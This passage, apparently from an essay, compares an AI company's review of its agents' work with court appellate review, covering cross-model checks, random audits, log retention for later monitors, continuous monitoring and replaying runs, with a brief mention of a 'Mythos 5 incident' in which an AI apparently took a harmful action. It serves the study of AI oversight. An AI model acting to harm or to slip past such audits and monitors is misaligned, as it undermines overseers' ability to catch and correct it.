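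A company has to create the disagreement itself by having a different model read some of the same cases. But one advantage of shared errors is that when a person finds a mistake by one copy, the company knows where to look for thousands more and can apply one correction to every copy.

A judge who hears about a reversal may become more careful, but an agent normally doesn't learn that someone audited another copy unless the company trains on the result or adds it to the agent's instructions. Spending part of the review budget on random audits is therefore easier to justify as measurement than as deterrence.

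Declining review can also be less final for an AI company than for a court. When the Supreme Court declines a case, the ruling below normally stands for good, but an AI company can keep a log and read it again next year with a better monitor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that AI systems leave extensive logs, written reasoning and activations, which make their work easier to audit than equivalent human work. Companies can also monitor AI systems continuously, which people would not accept for themselves. Unlike a court, a company can also replay a run from just before a harmful action and change one detail to see whether the AI acts differently, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 incident.
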